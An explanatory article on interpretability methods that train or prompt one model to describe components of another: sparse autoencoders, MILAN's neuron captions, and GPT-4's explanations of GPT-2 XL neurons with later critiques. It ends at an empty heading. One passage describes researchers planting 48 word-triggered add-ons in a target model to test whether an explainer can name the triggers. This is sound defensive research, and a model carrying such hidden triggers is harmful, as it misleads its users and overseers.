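# Training models to explain the components of other neural networks

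## What it means to train one model to explain a part of another

A neural network is a long arithmetic function whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. Its developers can read every weight and every intermediate number it computes on a given input, but they can't tell from those numbers alone what any of them are for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. Doing this by hand is slow, so some researchers now train a second neural network to do part of the work. They give the second network a record of some part of the first, and train it to return a description, a label or a prediction.

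The network under study is the target model, and the part being explained is a component. The second network is an auxiliary model, and it is also an explainer if it answers in ordinary language. Recent papers often call such systems "metamodels". *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) refers to a "metamodels research programme" in which language models interpret the internals of other language models. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), this programme is attractive because it turns interpretability into a matter of choosing a training objective. The same objective can then be used for many target models, whereas older work built a separate method for each setting.

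### The parts of a transformer

Apart from some early work on image networks, the target models here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds something to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, one more matrix converts this sum into a score for each possible next token.

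A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and it moves information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

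where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $d_h$ is the size of the head, and the four $W$s are weight matrices. The numbers $a_{ij}$ form the attention pattern, a table of how much each position draws on each earlier one. Two of the matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, fix the pattern. The other two fix what the head carries across once the pattern is in place. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, so anyone who looks only at a head's attention pattern sees where its information comes from and not what the information is.

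The second block, the feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. It computes $n = g(xW_{in})$ and adds $nW_{out}$ to the residual stream. The function $g$ is a simple nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $n$ is the activation of one neuron. The neuron's input weights, a column of $W_{in}$, determine when it activates. Its output weights, a row of $W_{out}$, are added to the stream in proportion to its activation. After training, only the activations change with the input.

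Because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. The residual stream has no such natural units, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's outputs. Researchers therefore study directions in the stream rather than its individual coordinates. These directions are vectors that they take to represent one concept each.

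### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Explaining a network by writing down what each neuron detects is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

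The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small artificial networks. A thousand-dimensional space can hold only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each property of the input is rare, so that few are present at once, a network can give every property its own direction with only a little interference between them. Each neuron then contributes to many directions.

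Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model predicts that token perfectly and gives equal probability to the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for the first two kinds, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two kinds of input, even though this model has no superposition.

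### Sparse autoencoders and features

If the meaningful units are directions and not neurons, someone has to find the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, a direction together with its strength on each input, is a feature. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two equations are

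$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

The first rebuilds the activation vector $x$ from the feature directions $d_i$ and an offset $b$. The second computes the strength $f_i$ of each feature by comparing $x$ with a learned vector $e_i$, adding a learned constant $c_i$ and setting any negative result to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, which keeps most strengths at zero.

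*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which three features fit into two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Let (1, 0) stand for French text, (−0.5, 0.87) for program code and (−0.5, −0.87) for legal citations. Neither coordinate represents a single feature. The first, for example, rises with French and falls with the other two. Set $b$ and the $c_i$ to zero and let each $e_i$ equal $d_i$. An input that contains code at strength 2 gives the vector (−1, 1.73). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving strengths of 0, 2 and 0, which match the input.

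With French and code both present at strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the SAE returns 0.5 for each, half the true value. With all three present equally, the directions cancel to zero, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could distinguish that input from an empty one. The method depends on such combinations being rare. The penalty adds another error because it favors small strengths. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss in the code example is lowest when the SAE returns 1.9 rather than 2.

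A real SAE has to learn its directions from data. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and closely examined one dictionary of 4,096 features. Many of these features were far easier to interpret than the neurons, which makes features better candidates for description, but they are still only candidates. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary (theirs ranged from 512 to 131,072 features), and the reconstruction loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the text used for training. SAEs trained on general web text mostly lacked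 a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

### The recipe, and its simplest case

After choosing a component to describe, the researcher decides what to give the auxiliary model as input. The input may be a set of examples, usually passages of text with the component's activation marked on each token, or a vector, either an activation or a direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues feed in a direction by adding it to the auxiliary model's own residual stream at a placeholder token, rescaled to match the length of the vector already there. For an attention head, the input may be its attention pattern, and for any component it may be the raw weights, which require no example text. The choice of input limits what the explanation can contain. Example texts show when a neuron activates, but only on the texts included, and they don't show how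 the neuron then affects the output.

The training signal measures how good the auxiliary model's answer is. The answer can be a sentence, a label from a fixed list, or a number.

The linear probe is the smallest auxiliary model that fits this pattern. To test whether a layer encodes that a text is French, a researcher collects the layer's activation vectors $h$ on French and other texts, labels each vector as French or not, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. The component being explained is the layer, the probe's input is an activation vector, the training signal is the human labels, and the probe's answer is one number.

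Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but a good score doesn't show that the target model uses the property being probed. Shi and colleagues note that many properties of the input are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks. They also review experiments by Gurnee and co-workers on single neurons that detect French. Removing one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A probe also tests only for a property chosen in advance, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

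An explainer can in principle name something nobody asked about, and it doesn't need special training. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys a procedure in which a researcher shows a general model such as GPT-4 the passages that most activate a neuron and asks what they have in common, without changing the model's weights. This is convenient, but the descriptions vary with the prompt's wording and the choice of model, and they tend to be too broad. A prompted model also needs its evidence as text, whereas a trained explainer can learn to take in a vector directly, as activation oracles do when they answer questions about the state of a layer. A trained explainer can also learn regularities in the target model's components that no general model has encountered, along with any mistakes in its training signal.

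### Why work on parts

People most want to know about the whole model, such as what its goals are or which political biases it has. The ideal tool would be an auxiliary model that read all the weights and answered these questions directly, but nobody has one, for two practical reasons.

The first is size. The target model of De Schamphelaere and colleagues has 27 billion parameters. At one weight per token, a context window (the amount of input a language model can take in at once) of a million tokens would hold only 1/27,000 of them. A single attention head with a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and a head size of 128 has about 2.1 million weights, which would fit in that window if each token encoded several weights. The head's attention pattern on a text of 100 tokens has 5,050 entries.

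The second reason is that components provide far more training examples than whole models do. To learn to report political bias from weights, an auxiliary model would need many target models whose biases were already known, and training thousands of language models for this purpose would be extremely expensive. Researchers who have trained a network to turn weights back into source code relied on small transformers compiled from programs they already had. A single language model, such as GPT-2 XL from 2019, contains 307,200 neurons, each of which can serve as an example.

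That makes single heads and layers easier targets, but they may not be the right units, and even a perfect description of a badly chosen part may be of little use. Sharkey and colleagues collect evidence that attention heads are also polysemantic, that some representations spread over several layers, and that a whole layer is too coarse a unit.

### No list of correct answers

Components are abundant, but their correct descriptions are unknown. Most networks, by contrast, learn from examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs. Researchers can run the target model to get a neuron's exact activation on any text, and they can measure the effect of switching the neuron off. But no designer gave the neuron a purpose, and several descriptions may fit the same activations equally well. Elhage, Hume and colleagues used synthetic data because they had no ground truth for the features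 of a real model. In 2025, Feldhus and Kopf were still asking for a benchmark of components with agreed "gold" descriptions.

Each training signal is a way around this gap. People or language models can write the labels, though De Schamphelaere and colleagues regard these labels as "a guess about what activations contain". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses existing interpretability techniques as the ground truth, so an explainer that learns from them perfectly will also reproduce their errors.

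Instead of relying on a reference explanation, *Scalable end to end interpretability* (Steinhardt, 2025) proposes training auxiliary models on tasks that can be scored objectively, such as predicting the target model's behaviour from its activations. However, a network may predict well without holding its knowledge in a form that people can read. The paper therefore proposes forcing the information through a short list of concepts before the network makes its prediction.

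De Schamphelaere and colleagues train an auxiliary model to take a direction and write a text meant to activate it, rather than a description of it. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the target model's activations on the text. Anyone can check the result by running the target model. In batches of eight, the texts activated 89% of the SAE features held out from training. But someone still has to say what the eight texts have in common, and an explainer that used these texts described features less well than one that used ordinary passages found by search.

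The gap also makes failures hard to see. A fluent explainer's descriptions can score well with readers even when they have little faithfulness, which is the degree to which a description matches what the component does. The explainer may confabulate, producing a plausible but false description from its own knowledge of language rather than from the component. Researchers can be sure of catching this only when they planted the answer themselves. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did so with 48 small add-ons to their target model, each of which made it produce certain words after a trigger. Given the direction that detects the trigger, their auxiliary model named the trigger in 69% of samples when it was a theme such as Norway or dogs (counting the better of the direction's two signs), but never when it was a three-digit code.

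## Neurons in image models, described by a captioner trained on human labels

One way to get correct descriptions of components is to pay people to write them. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) did this for image models in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their explainer, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), was the first to write free-form descriptions of single neurons. Newer methods have surpassed it, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

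Earlier tools could only choose labels from a list. Network Dissection (2017) used images that people had labelled pixel by pixel, and gave each neuron the label whose pixels overlapped most with the regions where the neuron was active.

### From a neuron to a set of image regions

Most of MILAN's target models are convolutional networks. A neuron in such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so its activation on one image is a grid of numbers. Hernandez and colleagues run the target model on a large collection of images and keep the 15 that activate the neuron most. In each image, they highlight the region where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th-percentile activation. These 15 images with their highlighted regions are the neuron's exemplar set, $E$.

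The researchers showed exemplar sets to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images". Three workers described each of about 20,000 neurons, producing some 60,000 descriptions. Each description took about 30 seconds and earned the worker $0.08, so the researchers paid workers just under $5,000 for the whole dataset, MILANNOTATIONS.

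The neurons came from seven target models. AlexNet and ResNet-152 (both image classifiers) and BigGAN (an image generator) each appear in two versions, one trained on the object photographs of ImageNet and one on the scenes of Places365. The seventh is DINO, a vision transformer. Existing caption datasets were unsuitable because they describe whole scenes, whereas the workers who labeled these neurons wrote descriptions like "upper portion of animal legs" and "two of the same object next to each other".

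The captioner has two parts. A pretrained image classifier converts each of the 15 images into a vector drawn mainly from the highlighted region. A small recurrent network then writes the description one word at a time, recalculating how much weight to give each vector at each word. Training keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the recurrent network to maximize the probability of the workers' descriptions.

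The target model affects the description only by determining which images and regions go into the set. The captioner never receives the model's weights or the neuron's activation values, so MILAN is easy to apply to new architectures.

### Why the most probable caption is too generic

The trained captioner estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the set $E$. The most probable description can be a poor choice because people often write something accurate but uninformative. For example, workers described one AlexNet neuron as "text" when it responded specifically to text on screens. Hernandez noted in MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* that an image classifier has many neurons that detect dogs, so "dog" may be true of many of them without distinguishing between them.

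MILAN therefore uses a second network, a language model trained only on the text of the descriptions. It estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any neuron at all. The selection rule maximises the pointwise mutual information between the description and the image set:

$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log \frac{p(d, E)}{p(d)\,p(E)} = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

By Bayes' rule, this also equals $\log p(E \mid d) - \log p(E)$. Since $p(E)$ is the same for every description, maximizing this quantity selects the description that makes this set of images most probable. "Dog" scores poorly because it would fit the image sets of many other neurons just as well.

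In this invented example, a neuron responds to pointed dog ears. Of 100 people who look at its images, 30 write "dogs" and 20 write "pointed dog ears". Across all neurons, people write "dogs" one time in 10 and "pointed dog ears" one time in 1,000. The example's third row is a garbled string that hardly anyone would write.

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | pmi | Weighted, $\lambda = 0.2$ |
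|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.74 |
| pointed dog ears | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5.30 | −0.23 |
| ears pointed shepherd of | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | −4.14 |

The most probable caption is "dogs", but it is only three times as likely for this neuron as for an average one, while "pointed dog ears" is 200 times as likely. Under the pure rule, however, the garbled string scores highest, because dividing by a tiny $p(d)$ inflates the score of any rare description. Hernandez and colleagues found a version of this problem when the rule penalised common words such as "the" and produced clumsy text. They reduced the weight of the second term, scoring each description by $\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$ with $\lambda = 0.2$, and considered only 50 candidates that the captioner rated as probable. In the example, "pointed dog ears" scores highest under the weighted rule.

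### Agreement with human annotators

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on part of the dataset and compared its output with the workers' descriptions of the remaining neurons. They used BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts match in meaning. *BERTScore* (2019) includes an optional rescaling that puts randomly paired sentences near 0 and most other scores between 0 and 1. MILAN's results appear to use this rescaling.

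MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four classifiers, each left out of training in turn. Taking the most probable caption instead gave 0.27 to 0.34, and Network Dissection gave 0.21 to 0.25. The mutual-information rule added 0.01 to 0.08 over the most probable caption, depending on the classifier.

The transfer tests changed one thing at a time:

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
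| 90% of a network's neurons | the other 10% | 0.28–0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet models | Places365 models | 0.30 |
| Places365 models | ImageNet models | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | Image generator | 0.34 |
| Image generator | Classifiers | 0.27 |

MILAN still works on networks it was not trained on. Its scores, though they look low, are higher than the workers' agreement with one another, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on the target model. Given the same 15 images, three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". A captioner trained on thousands of such answers can beat human agreement by using typical wording, which is fairly close to what everyone writes.

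Agreement with human annotations is weak evidence that a description is good. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods with the human annotations of 103 neurons, chosen because at least two of the three annotators gave similar descriptions. Labeling every neuron "depictions" produced better average agreement than MILAN or either of two newer methods on all three similarity measures. Using a stronger captioner doesn't help much. In *DeViL* (2023), two newer captioners trained on the same annotations averaged 0.381 and 0.382, against 0.362 for MILAN, which suggests that noise in the labels limits performance.

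Hernandez and colleagues call their agreement tests a sanity check and argue that the real test is whether the descriptions help someone do something with a model.

### Three uses

Hernandez and colleagues first used the descriptions to find out which neurons matter in a ResNet-18 classifier. They ranked the neurons by properties of their descriptions, then switched them off 2% at a time while tracking accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell faster than under random removal when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, such as animals and vehicles. But adjectives are most common in descriptions of early layers and mismatched words in descriptions of late ones, so the rankings also differ in which layers lose neurons first. The experiment therefore doesn't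 show that neurons for attributes matter more regardless of layer.

The second use was to audit 12 classifiers that other researchers had trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred to protect the people in the photographs. Hernandez and colleagues searched MILAN's descriptions of these models for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", then checked the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 neurons selective for human faces, only a third fewer than the 213 in the same models trained on ordinary ImageNet. A few of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or to Asian faces. The manual check makes false positives unlikely, but the totals leave out any face neuron that MILAN described in other words.

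For the third use, the researchers planted a spurious cue and tried to remove it. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, the printed name was random and usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8% on these images, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text.

MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. The researchers ranked these 300 by how much ordinary validation accuracy dropped when each was removed, then deleted the least important first. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the cue. When they ranked all neurons the same way, without using the descriptions, deleting neurons raised accuracy by less than 1%.

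This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the outcome is the target model's accuracy, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the descriptions. The 4.9-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the misleading test images to decide when to stop deleting neurons. When they used only ordinary validation images, they stopped at eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

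### What human labels buy and what they cost

Labels written by people don't depend on any language model. If one language model writes a description and a similar one grades it, they may share wrong assumptions that the grade won't reveal. Workers who label image regions can make mistakes too, but different ones. They can also describe shapes, textures and spatial relations that no ready-made list of concepts contains.

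The captioner, however, learns from workers who saw only each neuron's strongest examples and never images that left it inactive. If all 15 regions show red apples, a worker can't tell whether the neuron detects red things, apples or only red apples. Training then rewards the captioner for matching the worker's guess. It never tests whether the description predicts the neuron's activation on a new image, so it doesn't correct wrong guesses.

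The captioner is unreliable on things its annotations don't cover. It described a neuron that responded to brass instruments as "noodle dishes", and one that workers had labelled "sea life" as "similar color patterns". Collecting more labels is affordable for everyday photographs but slower for images that need expert annotators. The captioner's descriptions are also plainer than the workers'. They average 2.7 words rather than 4.5, and use about 1,000 different words rather than 4,600.

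### Later methods without a trained captioner

Within months, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) described image neurons without collecting any labels. It used CLIP, a public model that scores how well a text fits an image. The method needs a list of candidate concepts, and it gives each neuron the one whose CLIP scores across many images best match the neuron's activations. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

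Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, describes neurons without a preset list of concepts. It adds close-up crops of the most active regions to the image collection, and an off-the-shelf captioner describes the images that activate the neuron most. GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate, and the target model processes them. The method selects the description whose pictures activate the neuron strongly and resemble the original images. This last step tests the descriptions on the target model, which MILAN does not do.

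Bai and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare descriptions of 800 ResNet-50 neurons from four methods. The workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's description as the best 51% of the time and MILAN's 13% of the time. Workers saw the images with the highest average activation, and Bai and colleagues concede that images with the highest peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better. But Describe-and-Dissect also did better than MILAN on output neurons, where the correct answer is the name of a class. On one measure of sentence similarity to the class names, its descriptions scored 0.46 and MILAN's scored 0.28.

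Two other groups of tests don't rely on ratings of the top images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generated images from each description and measured how often they activated the neuron more than ordinary images did, with 0.5 being chance. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) correlated each neuron's activations on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with an image-text model's estimates of whether the description applied.

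| Test on ResNet-50 | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd rating from 1 to 5 (Bai and colleagues) | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| Generated images (Kopf and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.95 | not tested |
| Correlation over all images (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

MILAN does badly on both tests. It came last of eight methods in the correlation test. Its poor result with generated images comes partly from labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard to draw, although Kopf and colleagues reply that a good description should be understandable enough to illustrate.

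The same test weakens the case for Describe-and-Dissect, which fell behind the simpler CLIP-Dissect when all images were counted. Oikarinen and colleagues then had crowd workers judge whether each description applied to a sample of images. Averaged over two target models, the correlation was 0.12 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect. The best method scored 0.19. It chose descriptions from a fixed set of concepts but fitted them to the neuron's whole range of activations.

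The more recent *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) repeats the check against the target model for ten rounds. In each round, a language model proposes a concept, LINE generates images of it and measures the neuron's activation, and the result is used to propose a better concept. On ResNet-50, LINE scored 0.97 on the generated-image test, compared with 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect. Part of this lead is expected, because LINE selects the description whose generated images activate the neuron most, which is close to what the test measures.

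## Neurons in language models, explained from example texts

A neuron in a language model responds to text, so another language model can directly read the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. MILAN's developers had graded its descriptions mainly by comparing them with descriptions people wrote. Bills and colleagues instead graded each explanation by how well a model that had only the explanation could predict when the neuron activates.

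They prompted GPT-4 with instructions and a few worked examples and didn't train it. But the research organisation Transluce later used their score to choose which descriptions to fine-tune its own explainers on.

### Explain, simulate, score

The first step is to write an explanation of each neuron. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron they kept the five excerpts with the highest activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the prompt that GPT-4 then receives. It lists each excerpt with one token per line and the activation next to it, rescaled from 0 to 10. GPT-4 responds with a short explanation, such as "words describing movement involving feet".

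In the second step, a simulator, again GPT-4, receives the explanation and new excerpts without their activations. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10. The predicted activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

The third step compares the predictions with the truth. Let $a_{st}$ be the neuron's real activation on token $t$ of excerpt $s$, and $\hat a_{st}$ the simulator's prediction. The simulation score is the correlation between the two over all tokens of all excerpts:

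$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2\;\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. Most neurons are rarely active, so a purely random test set would contain few activations to predict. The researchers therefore used ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random.

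Suppose a neuron responds to "together", mainly when it follows "get". GPT-2 XL has a neuron much like this. The activations below are invented, and the test is a single six-token sentence.

| | They | get | together | and | sing | together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "the word 'together'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Predicted from "'together' after 'get'" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

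The real activations average 2. Their differences from that average are −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 and 0, whose squares sum to 80. The first set of predictions averages 3, with differences of −3, −3, 6, −3, −3 and 6, whose squares sum to 108. The products of the paired differences sum to 72, so the score is $72/\sqrt{80 \times 108}$, or 0.77. The same calculation for the narrower explanation gives $72/\sqrt{80 \times 66}$, or 0.99.

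The broad explanation loses points only because the sentence happens to contain a second "together". On "They get together and sing", both explanations would lead to the same predictions and score 1.

A wrong prediction may also matter more or less to what GPT-2 XL goes on to write, and the correlation ignores this. Bills and colleagues devised a second measure for it, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give as

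$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x, n{=}s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x, n{=}\mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the target model's normal output on text $x$, and $D$ measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The numerator replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones, and the denominator replaces them with the neuron's average, $\mu$. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as the average does. This score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

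### Most neurons scored poorly

The average score was 0.15. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, and described most of them as "not very interesting". *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows a typical success: GPT-4 explained a neuron in layer 5 as responding to citations, and the neuron did activate on a reference to the Testament of Moses. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the more unusual neurons that Bills and colleagues found. One responds to "had" in sentences about how things could have been different, and another to a break in a sequence, such as 1, 2, 3, 5.

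Contractors also wrote explanations, which scored higher than GPT-4's but still low. A better explainer would therefore still have scored low on most neurons. Some neurons may have no short description because they respond to several unrelated things. In other cases the explanation may be right but the simulator may fail to use it, since even GPT-4 was worse at simulating than people were. A low score doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

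Scores rose slowly as the explainer model grew but fell steeply as the target model grew, which was a problem for a method meant to help people oversee the largest models. Scores also fell with depth inside GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI suggested that larger models may do worse because their later layers are harder to explain.

Revising the explanations raised their scores. GPT-4 proposed texts that might contradict its explanation, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation using the results. In the invented example, "sing together" would be a useful text to propose. Training target models whose neurons use a different nonlinearity also raised the scores.

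The third change was to explain directions in a layer instead of individual neurons. The researchers began with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, then held the simulated values fixed and adjusted the direction to correlate better with them. Repeating this cycle in layer 10 produced directions with an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the procedure changes the component to fit the explanation. However, it does show that the layer contains directions that are much easier to describe than its neurons, which is the same reason researchers give for training SAEs.

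Lee and colleagues reran the method with different prompts. They gave the explainer the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most activating tokens, instead of putting a number beside every token. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. On randomly chosen neurons, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 0.096 to 0.125, while GPT-4's barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.124. Their simulator was a version of GPT-3.5, so these scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

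They also found that readers can rate an explanation highly even when it predicts badly. Five of the researchers rated GPT-4's explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. Explanations from the original prompt received an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, but on neurons selected in the same way, that prompt's explanations had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The weaker simulator probably accounts for some of that gap.

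Even the meaning of 0.15 is uncertain, because the score depends on how the test set was put together. OpenAI's files list the five strongly activating excerpts first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, took 400 of the neurons and tested a rule that used only this order, not the explanations. It scored 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Knowing which half of the excerpts strongly activate the neuron can therefore raise the correlation considerably, even without knowing what the neuron responds to. Chen shows that the absolute level of the scores reveals little about the explanations, but not that the scores rank neurons wrongly.

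### Testing the best explanations

The explanations in OpenAI's dataset that most deserved trust were those that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a random 300 of these roughly 1,700 explanations. They read each one as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every string that fits the explanation, and on no others.

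The researchers tested the two halves of the claim separately. For the first, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence, then measured whether the neuron activated. For the second, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

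The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations (the precision), and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit the explanations (the recall). F1, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained real information, but they were wrong too often to rely on. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, explained as responding to the names of scientists and artists, activated on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking.

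High simulation scores didn't prevent this. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in the test. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so "2001" would have to appear in one of the five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the explanation can get a perfect score in the other 99.5% of tests. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. All 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, a range that leaves little room for a correlation, but users still can't find the reliable explanations by picking the very highest scores.

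Huang and colleagues then asked whether the target model uses these neurons for the concepts in their explanations. Their test, called an interchange intervention, needs a task that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the activations of certain neurons. They then run it on the 2023 sentence with those activations swapped in. The model should now answer 2001 if the neurons carry the year, and still answer 2024 if they don't.

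The researchers applied the test to groups of neurons explained as responding to numbers, verbs, places or times, which together cover 27% of the explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. In each layer they swapped a growing share of the neurons, beginning with those whose explanations scored highest. On most tasks these neurons had no more effect than equally many neurons chosen at random. Only the neurons explained as responding to numbers had a larger effect.

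Part of the problem is that when a concept is spread over many neurons, changing a few can't alter it. Huang and colleagues never found a task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. But they also tried a simpler method, choosing the neurons whose activations correlated best with the relevant words, and these had far more effect than the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect of the whole layer. GPT-4's explanations had therefore failed to identify influential neurons that a simpler method could find.

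### What the original authors could reply

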